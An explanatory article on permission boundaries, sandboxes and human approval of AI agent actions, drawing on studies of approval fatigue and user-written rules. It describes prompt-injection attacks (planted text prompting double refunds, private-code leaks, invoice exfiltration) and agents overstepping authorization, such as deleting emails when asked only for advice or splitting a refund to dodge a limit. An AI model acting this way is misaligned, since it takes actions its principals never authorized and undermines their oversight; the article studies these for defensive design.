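# Whether explicit permission boundaries let organizations give AI agents more autonomy safely

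## What a permission boundary is and what is claimed for it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools in a loop. If a customer's kettle is broken, an agent can look up the order, issue a refund and write to confirm it, rather than just explain how to complain, as a chatbot would. Organizations now use agents to edit code, sort mail, answer customers and spend money, and must decide how much an agent may do before a person reviews its work. One approach is to have a person approve every action before it runs, which engineers call a human-in-the-loop design. This is slow, and people who answer many such requests pay less and less attention to them, a problem called approval fatigue.

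The usual alternative is a permission boundary, which is an explicit limit on what actions an agent may take and on which resources. Someone sets it before the agent acts, and whatever lies inside it is the agent's scope. The companies that make agents say that an organization with such a boundary can stop watching each step and give the agent more autonomy with less risk. Whether they are right depends on what the boundary blocks, how well people were checking the agent's steps before, and how much more the agent does once it no longer has to wait for them.

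The example here is an invented online shop that uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads orders, emails customers and issues refunds of up to $100 each. The shop is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organization the agent acts for.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a program around it, called the harness, which passes it information and carries out its requests. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe the sequence in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The model receives a list of tools with their definitions and writes a structured request, known as a tool call. The harness executes the request and returns the result to the model, which may use it in the next request. For example, when a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the shop's agent might call the order database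 to get the record of a $64 kettle, call the payment service to refund $64, and call the mail server to tell the customer.

A boundary can work between an agent's request to use a tool and the execution of that request. Surapani and colleagues write that "the model proposes"; the surrounding system still has to establish whose authority is behind the request, decide whether to allow it, and keep a record. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a commercial product built this way. The customer's security staff write rules outside the agent's code, and a gateway checks each request against them before allowing or denying access to the tool.

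### What the agent can touch, and when it must ask

*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, describes every permission system as an answer to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for each. OpenAI describes the sandbox setting as what Codex can do technically, and the approval policy as when it must stop for the user. A sandbox is an environment, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limits the files and network an agent can reach. Codex's sandbox setting ranges from read-only access, through editing within a working folder, to full access with no sandbox. Under the strictest approval policy, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under a middle policy it asks when a task needs to leave the sandbox, and under the loosest it never asks.

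Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent product, also uses standing rules that allow a kind of action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. In the example on the UT Austin slides, the agent may read files freely, must ask before sending code to a shared repository, and may not read the folder that holds the user's login keys.

The two settings can be combined in any way. An agent with full access that never asks for approval has no controls on it, while a read-only agent that never asks is unattended but can't change anything. The shop has the same choice about large refunds. Its refund tool can reject any request above $100 or forward it to a manager. The limit is $100 either way, but a manager can approve a bad refund.

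A boundary that forwards out-of-bounds actions to a person for approval greatly reduces how often the agent has to ask. In an illustrative snapshot that OpenAI published of its internal use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, so only 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The company notes that the ratio depends on the task and the settings.

### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

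Computer security had most of these ideas long before language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The best known is least privilege, under which every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, an agent that issues refunds doesn't need to change prices, so the shop gives it no access to the price list. Saltzer and Schroeder's reason was that least privilege mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It reduces the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it holds, but doesn't determine how often the agent makes mistakes within that access.

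Two of their other principles apply directly to drawing a boundary. The first is that access should be off by default. A mistake in a list of allowed things tends to block something legitimate, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through and may go unnoticed. The second is that the system should check every access. Their glossary also has an entry for the approval prompt, under the name "prescript". It is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

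Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because an agent chooses its tools as it works, so nobody knows in advance exactly which ones a task will need. It is easier to give the agent broad credentials at the start and leave them in place. This creates what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority, which is authority that its user exercises without selecting it. The paper's analogy is a world where doors have no keys and open when the right person walks up. A program that opens a file on a Unix computer uses ambient authority because it presents no credential for that particular file. The refund agent does too if the harness holds the shop's payment credential all day and uses it for every refund, whatever prompted the request.

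Ambient authority leads to a kind of accident called the confused deputy, in which a program misuses its own authority at someone else's prompting. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its home directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user gave the compiler the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing data. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate.

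An agent that reads other people's messages is exposed to the same problem through prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads and meant to redirect it. For example, a customer's complaint might contain a sentence telling the agent to refund the order twice. The customer cannot issue refunds, but the agent can, so the payment service receives two valid requests. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. The shop's $100 limit caps the cost of each such request but does not distinguish planted requests from genuine ones.

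### Permitted, authorized and told

People conflate three things when they talk about what an agent is "allowed" to do: what the software permits, what the principal authorized, and what the agent was told. The shop's software will process any refund up to $100, on any order, any number of times. The shop authorized much less, only refunds to customers whose goods arrived broken or never arrived. It might have told the agent to "refund customers who have a valid complaint", but it relies entirely on the model's tendency to follow that instruction.

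What the software permits, what the shop has authorized and what the agent has been instructed to do can all differ. The software permits a $90 refund for a kettle with nothing wrong with it, which the shop never authorized. It rejects a $120 refund for a smashed lamp, which the shop would gladly have paid, and the shop loses some goodwill. Nobody authorized the agent to send an apology to the entire customer list, though no instruction forbids it. What the software permits can also differ from what the owner believes it permits. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a rule against commands beginning with a standard Unix deletion command will not stop a script that deletes the same files, because the rule governs the tool call and not the programs that the call starts.

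Saltzer and Schroeder considered an act unauthorized if it ran contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information, whether or not it also broke a constraint in the system. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) build a test of agents on the same distinction in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. Their opening example is a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she might archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived some threads and deleted a few messages without asking. The deleted messages were promotions and she has lost nothing important, yet the agent did what she had only asked it to advise on. This is overreach, an action beyond what the principal authorized, whether or not the software permits it and whether or not harm follows.

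Each task in their test has a contract that lists the instruction, the criteria for finishing the job, and the actions the agent is not authorized to take. The test environment deliberately leaves those actions technically possible, because being able to delete files, for example, is not the same as having permission to delete them. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix, so it finishes the job but exceeds its authority. Zhang and colleagues argue that overreach damages trust and the user's sense of control even when it does no other harm. That seems right, but this damage is separate from losses such as wrongly paid refunds or leaked code, and anyone who adds the two together should say so.

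A principal's authorization often has no clear limit for software to copy. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy away the generated files in their downloads. The agent can reasonably put a thumbnail image in the trash, since the user has 30 days to recover it. Permanently deleting the image is harder to justify, though the request is the same and the computer allows both actions. Pochampally had three computer-science students label 156 such scenarios according to whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. All three chose the same label in only 79. In twelve scenarios, the proposed action was one the user had not requested, such as changing a calendar entry when asked only to review the calendar. The majority still thought the agent should go ahead in eight of those twelve.

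A permission boundary is a stand-in for what the principal wants. Software can limit refunds to $100, but limiting them to customers with a fair complaint is much harder, because fairness is a judgment about the case and not a property of the request. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about the permissions that online services commonly issue, noting that a permission to send email doesn't specify the task, the proper recipient or the content.

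### The claim, in a form that can fail

OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Sandbox*, calls the sandbox "the boundary that lets Codex act autonomously without giving it unrestricted access". Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes boundaries, defined upfront, within which Claude Code "can work more freely with reduced risk". Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that constant approval requests slow work down and make users less attentive, so replacing many of them with fixed limits should improve both security and autonomy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports a later version of the argument, in which safety depends on deterministic limits and cannot rest solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards. OpenAI's account of its in-house practice (2026) keeps more human review, letting everyday low-risk actions run freely inside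 the boundary but stopping higher-risk ones for review. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, because they sell the agents and fewer interruptions make a better product.

The claim involves two comparisons. An agent with a boundary is almost certainly safer than the same agent doing the same work with no boundary and no supervision. The harder comparison is between the boundary and the reviewer it replaces, which is the one an organization makes when it drops approvals so that the agent can do more.

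A little arithmetic shows what the harder comparison requires. It is this reference's own and comes from none of the works named above. Suppose an agent attempts N actions over some period, and a share r of them would do harm. A boundary blocks a share b of the harmful actions, and a reviewer catches a share c of the harmful ones that remain. The number of harmful actions that get through is then

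N r (1 − b)(1 − c).

With a reviewer and no boundary, the agent takes N₀ actions and N₀ r (1 − c) harmful ones get through. With a boundary and no reviewer, it takes N₁ actions and N₁ r (1 − b) get through. If r is the same in both cases it cancels, and replacing the reviewer with the boundary is no worse only if

N₁ (1 − b) ≤ N₀ (1 − c).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clerk at the shop reviews the agent's 200 actions a day, of which 1% are harmful. The clerk catches half of the harmful ones, so one a day gets through. The shop then sets a permission boundary and moves the clerk to other work. The agent no longer has to wait for approval, so it attempts 1,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. The boundary must block nine of those ten, or 90%, to keep the number that get through at one a day. If it blocked 80%, it would stop a larger share of harmful actions than the clerk did,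 but two a day would get through, twice as many as before.

The share a boundary must block rises quickly with the number of actions:

| Growth in actions | Reviewer caught 10% | Reviewer caught 50% | Reviewer caught 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 times | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| 5 times | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times | 91% | 95% | 99% |

Approval fatigue helps the case for boundaries less than one might expect. Even if the reviewer had caught nothing, a boundary would have to block 80% of harmful actions to keep total harm from rising when the agent takes five times as many actions. An organization may accept more total harm in exchange for five times the work. Harm per action does not rise as long as b is at least as large as c, and for some businesses that is the sensible measure. But the claim is then that the extra work is worth the extra losses, rather than that the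 agent is as safe as before.

Many deployments have a person review requests that cross the boundary, as the shop's manager does with large refunds, and that person may approve a harmful action. If 95% of harmful actions cross the boundary and the reviewer refuses half of those, the effective value of b is 47.5%, well short of 90%. Fewer prompts should make the reviewer more attentive, according to the argument from fatigue, but the reviewer would have to refuse about 95% of those harmful actions, up from half, for b to reach 90%.

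The formula makes two large assumptions. The first is that all harmful actions are equally severe, so a mistaken $5 refund counts the same as a leaked customer list. A boundary that allows small errors but stops the most damaging ones could fail the inequality and still be well worth having. The second is that r, the harmful share, is constant. It might rise if the shop trusts its boundary and gives the agent harder complaints to settle. It might also rise if the agent finds a way around the boundary. For example, an agent that is refused a $150 refund might issue two $75 refunds instead, and the log would show a successful block even though the customer received the full $150.

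That last case is also a reason to be careful with any reported value of b. An organization can count the requests its boundary blocked, but b is a share of all harmful actions, so calculating it also requires counting the harmful actions that went through. These are hard to find in the shop's payment records, where a refund that should never have gone out looks like any other refund under $100. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized this difficulty in 1975. They wrote that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and that to prove a system meets it, one would have to show that every possible threat had been foreseen.

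## Asking a person to approve each action

How good a boundary has to be depends on how good the human reviewer was. In the formula above, c is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, and a shop that wants to move its clerk to other work needs a rough estimate of c. Several groups measured c, or something close to it, in 2026. Their results ranged from about 5% to about 76%, and the experiments differed in what the prompt showed, how many prompts came before it and how common harmful requests were.

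### Four ways to keep a person involved

The simplest design requires a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 pause for a user's approval, usually before a single command or tool call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code asked by default before running a command or changing a file. The company began to replace that default in August 2026. With per-action approval, the shop's clerk would separately approve looking up the kettle, paying the refund and emailing the customer. Programming tasks can require more approvals. Wang and colleagues note that one request to restructure a login module can produce dozens of prompts, many of which show only the raw command.

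Under plan approval, the agent writes out what it intends to do, and the person accepts or rejects the whole plan. Devin, a coding agent, stops for review twice, once after writing its plan and again after finishing the code. The clerk would read "refund the kettle and apologize" and click once. This takes less time, but the clerk has approved only a description of the work, and the agent may still get the amount wrong when it makes the payment.

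A company can also require approval only for risky actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving company, where a small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over the company's chat system. Microsoft has a similar feature that lets an agent operating a computer ask a named supervisor for confirmation or more information. This design already contains a permission boundary, because someone has to decide which actions count as risky.

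Finally, a person can watch the agent work and interrupt it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. But the person may step in too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that when an agent asks only after an irreversible act, the exchange is "notification rather than control". Similarly, a clerk who sees a refund leave the shop's account can stop the next refund but not that one.

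People combine these designs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it live and reviewing the result afterwards. An organization that drops approval prompts may therefore keep much of its other oversight, and what it loses depends on how much the prompts added.

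### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer would also have a high approval rate if nearly every request were harmless, so the rate alone does not show that users are approving by reflex.

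Suppose a share r of requests are harmful, and a reviewer refuses a share c of those and a share f of the harmless ones. The share of all requests refused is

r c + (1 − r) f.

The shop's agent makes 200 requests a day, two of them harmful, and the clerk refuses six, or 3%. A perfectly vigilant clerk might refuse both harmful requests and four harmless ones that looked odd, while a clerk who can't recognize harm might refuse six harmless requests and approve both harmful ones. Both clerks approve 97% of requests, so we can't infer c from the approval rate alone.

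Users' settings are better evidence that people find the prompts a burden. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks off or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. In one of those 31, the agent asked to run an installation script, a request that looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. These report counts can't be read as rates, because people don't report sessions that went well.

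Developers also admit to approving actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type this way. The share was only slightly lower among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among everyone else (67%). It was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). Respondents were somewhat more careful when the risk was greater. Only 21% often approved access to files containing secrets without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and connected tools.

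Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. Pull requests are proposed changes to a shared body of code, so the reviewers were judging finished work rather than single actions. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than earned trust, because reviewers who had only come to trust the agents should have kept inspecting as closely. But a reviewer with good reason for trust would also find less to comment on. The researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved, and their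 data don't show whether the decline in scrutiny let more bad code through.

### Approving a plan

The same Claude Code users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans they see, so they are evidently willing to say no when they have something to judge. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, because the user may want the work done differently. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had interrupted an agent because it misunderstood the task or went the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

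In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants using those strategies did not show an equally strong gain in stopping such actions once they were visible. In the notation used here, approving a plan seems to lower r, the harmful share, more dependably than it raises c.

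The participants' accounts help explain the difference. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that a risky moment called for their judgment. A plan presents the main decision at the start, when the person has nothing else to attend to, but the later steps still follow one after another. No strategy scored highest on all the participants' ratings, so Chen and colleagues don't recommend plans for everything. But their result suggests that a company replacing step-by-step approval with a boundary could keep plan approval with little added burden, since boundaries and plan approval serve different purposes.

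### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Measuring c takes requests known to be harmful. For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the same commands. The reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

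The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The automated reviewer stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had let through. Both blocked the same 137 commands, and 110 were blocked by neither. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943, while taking up the attention of more than a thousand people.

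Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest measurement so far of approval fatigue, but fatigue accounts for little of the problem, since about 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command even near the start. If every tester had stayed as alert as the early ones, the overall block rate would have been roughly 17% instead of 13.6%. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, either. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session, and people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

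The 13.6% figure is best treated as rough. Anthropic makes the product and published the result to justify making automated review the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with a live database. But they may also have been more careful than usual if they knew they were being evaluated. Each person saw only one swapped prompt, so the study also didn't measure how people behave after an unpleasant surprise. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behavior, but notes that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

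Academic researchers have found similarly low vigilance. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 participants realistic office tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that anything was wrong. They had to detect deception in the agent's work, which is arguably harder than recognizing one alarming command, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the rate in Anthropic's study. Still, it makes it less likely that Anthropic's low rate is peculiar to the company's own test.

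### Attention as a limited supply

If attention runs down with use, asking about more actions can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. Turan labeled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, choosing mostly hard cases: 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should be blocked. A guard program gives each action a risk score, lets it run if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

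q(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, for example, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and levels off at 20% after 65.

Lowering the threshold sends more dangerous actions to the reviewer, but also more harmless ones, which use up the same attention. Somewhere short of reviewing everything, the losses from fatigue overtake the gains:

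| Reviews before tiring | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action in a stream of routine ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, the malicious one got through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until the stream reached about 100.

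No people took part, and Turan says explicitly that the result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports simulations in which the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed fatigue, and concludes more narrowly that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. Turan also assumed a reviewer who starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers started at about 17%. With reviewers like those testers, cutting the number of prompts saves time but can't recover much safety.

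*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether a tired or inattentive reviewer can be made to pay attention. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes made an error that caused a visible test failure, and sometimes made a hidden error that the tests did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one and rated their confidence, their rating was four or five out of five.

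A visible failure seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. They caught a hidden error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible one, but in one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks involved checking code, not permission prompts. Still, the results are evidence against relying on a person to watch an agent that usually does well, since that person is likely to feel vigilant long after their checking has become superficial.

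### The case for careful review of a few actions

A tester who approves dozens of harmless commands and misses one bad one shows that a long run of prompts is a poor way to use a reviewer, not that people can't review an agent's actions. Surapani and colleagues would have people reapprove only consequential actions, such as payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and permission changes, so that the prompts stay meaningful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly holds that approving every action becomes impossible as agents take longer sequences of actions, and recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

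*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that such review can work. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are approved and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who sees only the pending action has no reason to refuse.

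The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval prompt and had each judge 12 requests, half of them harmful:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
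| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Between the barest prompt and the most helpful one, c rose from 45% to about 76%, though the last version's advantage over the full log is uncertain because the estimated range includes no difference. In a short session run by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, per-action approval blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than rules the participants had written themselves.

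The rate in ordinary work would probably be lower than 76%. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, which gave the volunteers good reason to check each one carefully. They also made only 12 decisions after two practice ones, too few to cause much fatigue. And they refused about one in seven harmless requests, which at the shop would mean denying refunds to many customers with broken kettles.

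Careful review is also slow. At 33 seconds per action, the clerk would need nearly two hours to check 200 actions and more than nine hours to check 1,000. If only 7.2% of actions needed approval, as in OpenAI's published snapshot of its own Codex use, the 1,000 actions would produce 72 requests and take about 40 minutes to check. If the boundary also sorted well enough that those 72 requests included nine of the ten harmful actions, one request in eight would be harmful, up from one in a hundred. That is much closer to the conditions in which the volunteers did well.

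So the strongest argument for human approval also supports a boundary that sends a person a few serious requests, with enough information to judge them. This depends heavily on which requests the boundary sends. If it lets most harmful actions run without approval, as it would for wrongly paid refunds under $100, the clerk carefully reviews the wrong requests. Nobody has yet tested the most important case, in which people judge rare, high-stakes requests with good evidence over weeks of real work.

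### The oversight a boundary has to replace

Human approval is a weak safeguard at a company whose staff click through bare prompts all day. By the earlier arithmetic, a boundary has to block only 14% of harmful actions to match reviewers who catch 13.6%, if the agent takes no more actions than before. If the agent takes five times as many, the boundary has to block 83%. To match reviewers who catch 76%, it would have to block 95% at that higher volume.

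Even a clerk who approves everything slows the agent down, because it has to wait for each click. If an agent misreads the refund policy, it might make 20 bad payments under manual approval before somebody notices, and several hundred without it. A boundary that only limits the size of each refund doesn't restrict how many the agent makes, so the shop would also need a limit on the day's total or on the number of refunds.

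People who supervise agents also catch mistakes that a list of permitted actions mostly cannot prevent. The developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues stepped in mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they had asked. Much of this happens on files the agent may edit and with tools it may use. Approval prompts for single commands are a poor way to catch such mistakes, and a company can drop most of them without losing much. But if it also stops reading plans and checking results, it loses the oversight that a permission boundary is least able to replace.

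## Writing the boundary in advance

Whoever writes a permission boundary has to decide about cases that haven't come up yet, in terms that software can check. The boundary is therefore partly a guess about what the agent will need, whereas a clerk who approves refunds one at a time sees each case before deciding it.

### What a rule can refer to

The simplest rule allows or forbids a tool. For example, the shop's agent may use the refund tool but not the price list. Rules can also limit the details of a request or the resources it reaches, but no single kind of limit covers everything.

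| What the rule limits | Example at the shop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The agent may issue refunds | It refunds any amount to anyone |
| Argument (a detail of the request) | Refunds go only to the card that paid | It refunds goods that arrived intact |
| File path | The agent may read only the returns folder | It emails a customer's form to a stranger |
| Web domain | The agent may visit only the courier's site | It enters private data on that site |
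| Amount | $100 per refund | It issues two $75 refunds for one order |
| Time | Access to payments ends after an hour | It makes bad payments within the hour |
| Consequence | The agent may never delete anything | Software fails to recognize a tool that deletes |

Permission rules can interact in ways their author didn't intend. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code checks rules that forbid an action first, then rules that require asking, then rules that allow it. The first match decides, however specific the other rules are. If a user forbids all commands for Amazon's cloud service but allows the one that lists stored files, the agent can't list the files. Rules can also block less than intended. A limit on web domains applies only to the agent's web-reading tool, so the handbook's sample settings also forbid a common command-line program that could fetch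 the same pages.

The permissions that online services issue cover a kind of operation, such as making transfers, but not its details. They are commonly issued through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that splitting these permissions into finer ones doesn't solve the problem because there are too many combinations of amount and recipient. Some amounts also aren't known until the agent looks something up, as when a user asks it to pay a quarter of a credit card balance.

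### Too wide for one task, too narrow for the next

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in separate repositories. With one common type of credential, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can change things. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two tools, both read-only. Attackers can exploit this extra access. Security researchers have reported an attack in which text planted in a public repository led an agent to copy its user's private code into public view.

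A credential that could only read one repository would have prevented that attack. But the user's next request may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. An owner who sets the boundary once has to make it wide enough for all three tasks or accept interruptions. The access an agent needs can also change within a single task. If a complaint about a cracked kettle turns out to involve a double charge, the shop's agent needs payment records that nobody expected it to read.

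People often assign a task without writing down its limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as restarting services and deleting old files. An answer key specified which objects the agent could change in each task. The agents proposed 143 actions outside those limits, and 132 of them broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the agents' tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove stale experiment files without saying whose, and it proposed deleting a colleague's.

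The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and software it covered. The products' automated reviewers had approved 67% to 92% of the 132 actions before the change, and approved 8% to 26% afterwards. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

Eight such sentences covered all 128 tasks, so a useful boundary can be short. But Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key. Their experiment shows how much a complete rule helps, but it doesn't show whether someone without the answers would write one.

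### Rules by people without a software background

Yan tested what boundaries ordinary users write. The participants were 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Eleven of the actions were necessary for those tasks. The other seven were overreach: the assistant offered to call the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, and post publicly that the user was traveling.

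The study compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the 44 participants. In the third, 35 people first wrote standing rules for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, they told the assistant to go ahead, ask first, or never do it. Actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

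| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model passes some actions to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person's own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

Everyone supervised the same number of actions, so by the earlier arithmetic the rules had to block at least as large a share of overreach as the people who approved each action. The rules blocked a share 20 percentage points smaller. The gap between the rules and the model-assisted design was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time either, though they might over a longer period, since people write them only once.

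The rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision to the user. Of the 140 rules, 114 required the assistant to ask, 16 forbade the action and 10 allowed it. The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules referred 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Users had therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

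Rules that decided an action without a prompt usually decided it well. "Never" and "allow" rules together covered 46 overreach actions and stopped 31 of them (67%), while participants denied only 33% of the overreach actions they were prompted about. People who write "never" are probably stricter to begin with, so the rules don't explain the whole difference. But many participants gave up this protection for their private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without disrupting the trip. Only 10 of the 35 participants wrote one, while 23 chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages.

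It is unclear why rule-writers approved so much. Strict participants saw fewer prompts because their "never" rules had already blocked the actions, but this can't explain why, across all 35 people and all seven actions, 60% of overreaching actions ran, compared with 40% when people approved each action individually. Perhaps someone who has already set a rule assumes that whatever reaches them has passed some check. Yan didn't test this, and notes that participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

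Some of the approved "overreach" may also have been welcome. All 31 rule-writers who got a prompt about calling the airport approved the call, as did 88% of the people asked to approve every action. A user who reads and accepts the offer has arguably authorized the call, even though it wasn't part of the original task, so it would be a mistake to treat all 148 actions as harm. Still, among people who saw a prompt, the rule-writers had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions, including the permanent deletion (59%, against 35% of those asked to approve every action).

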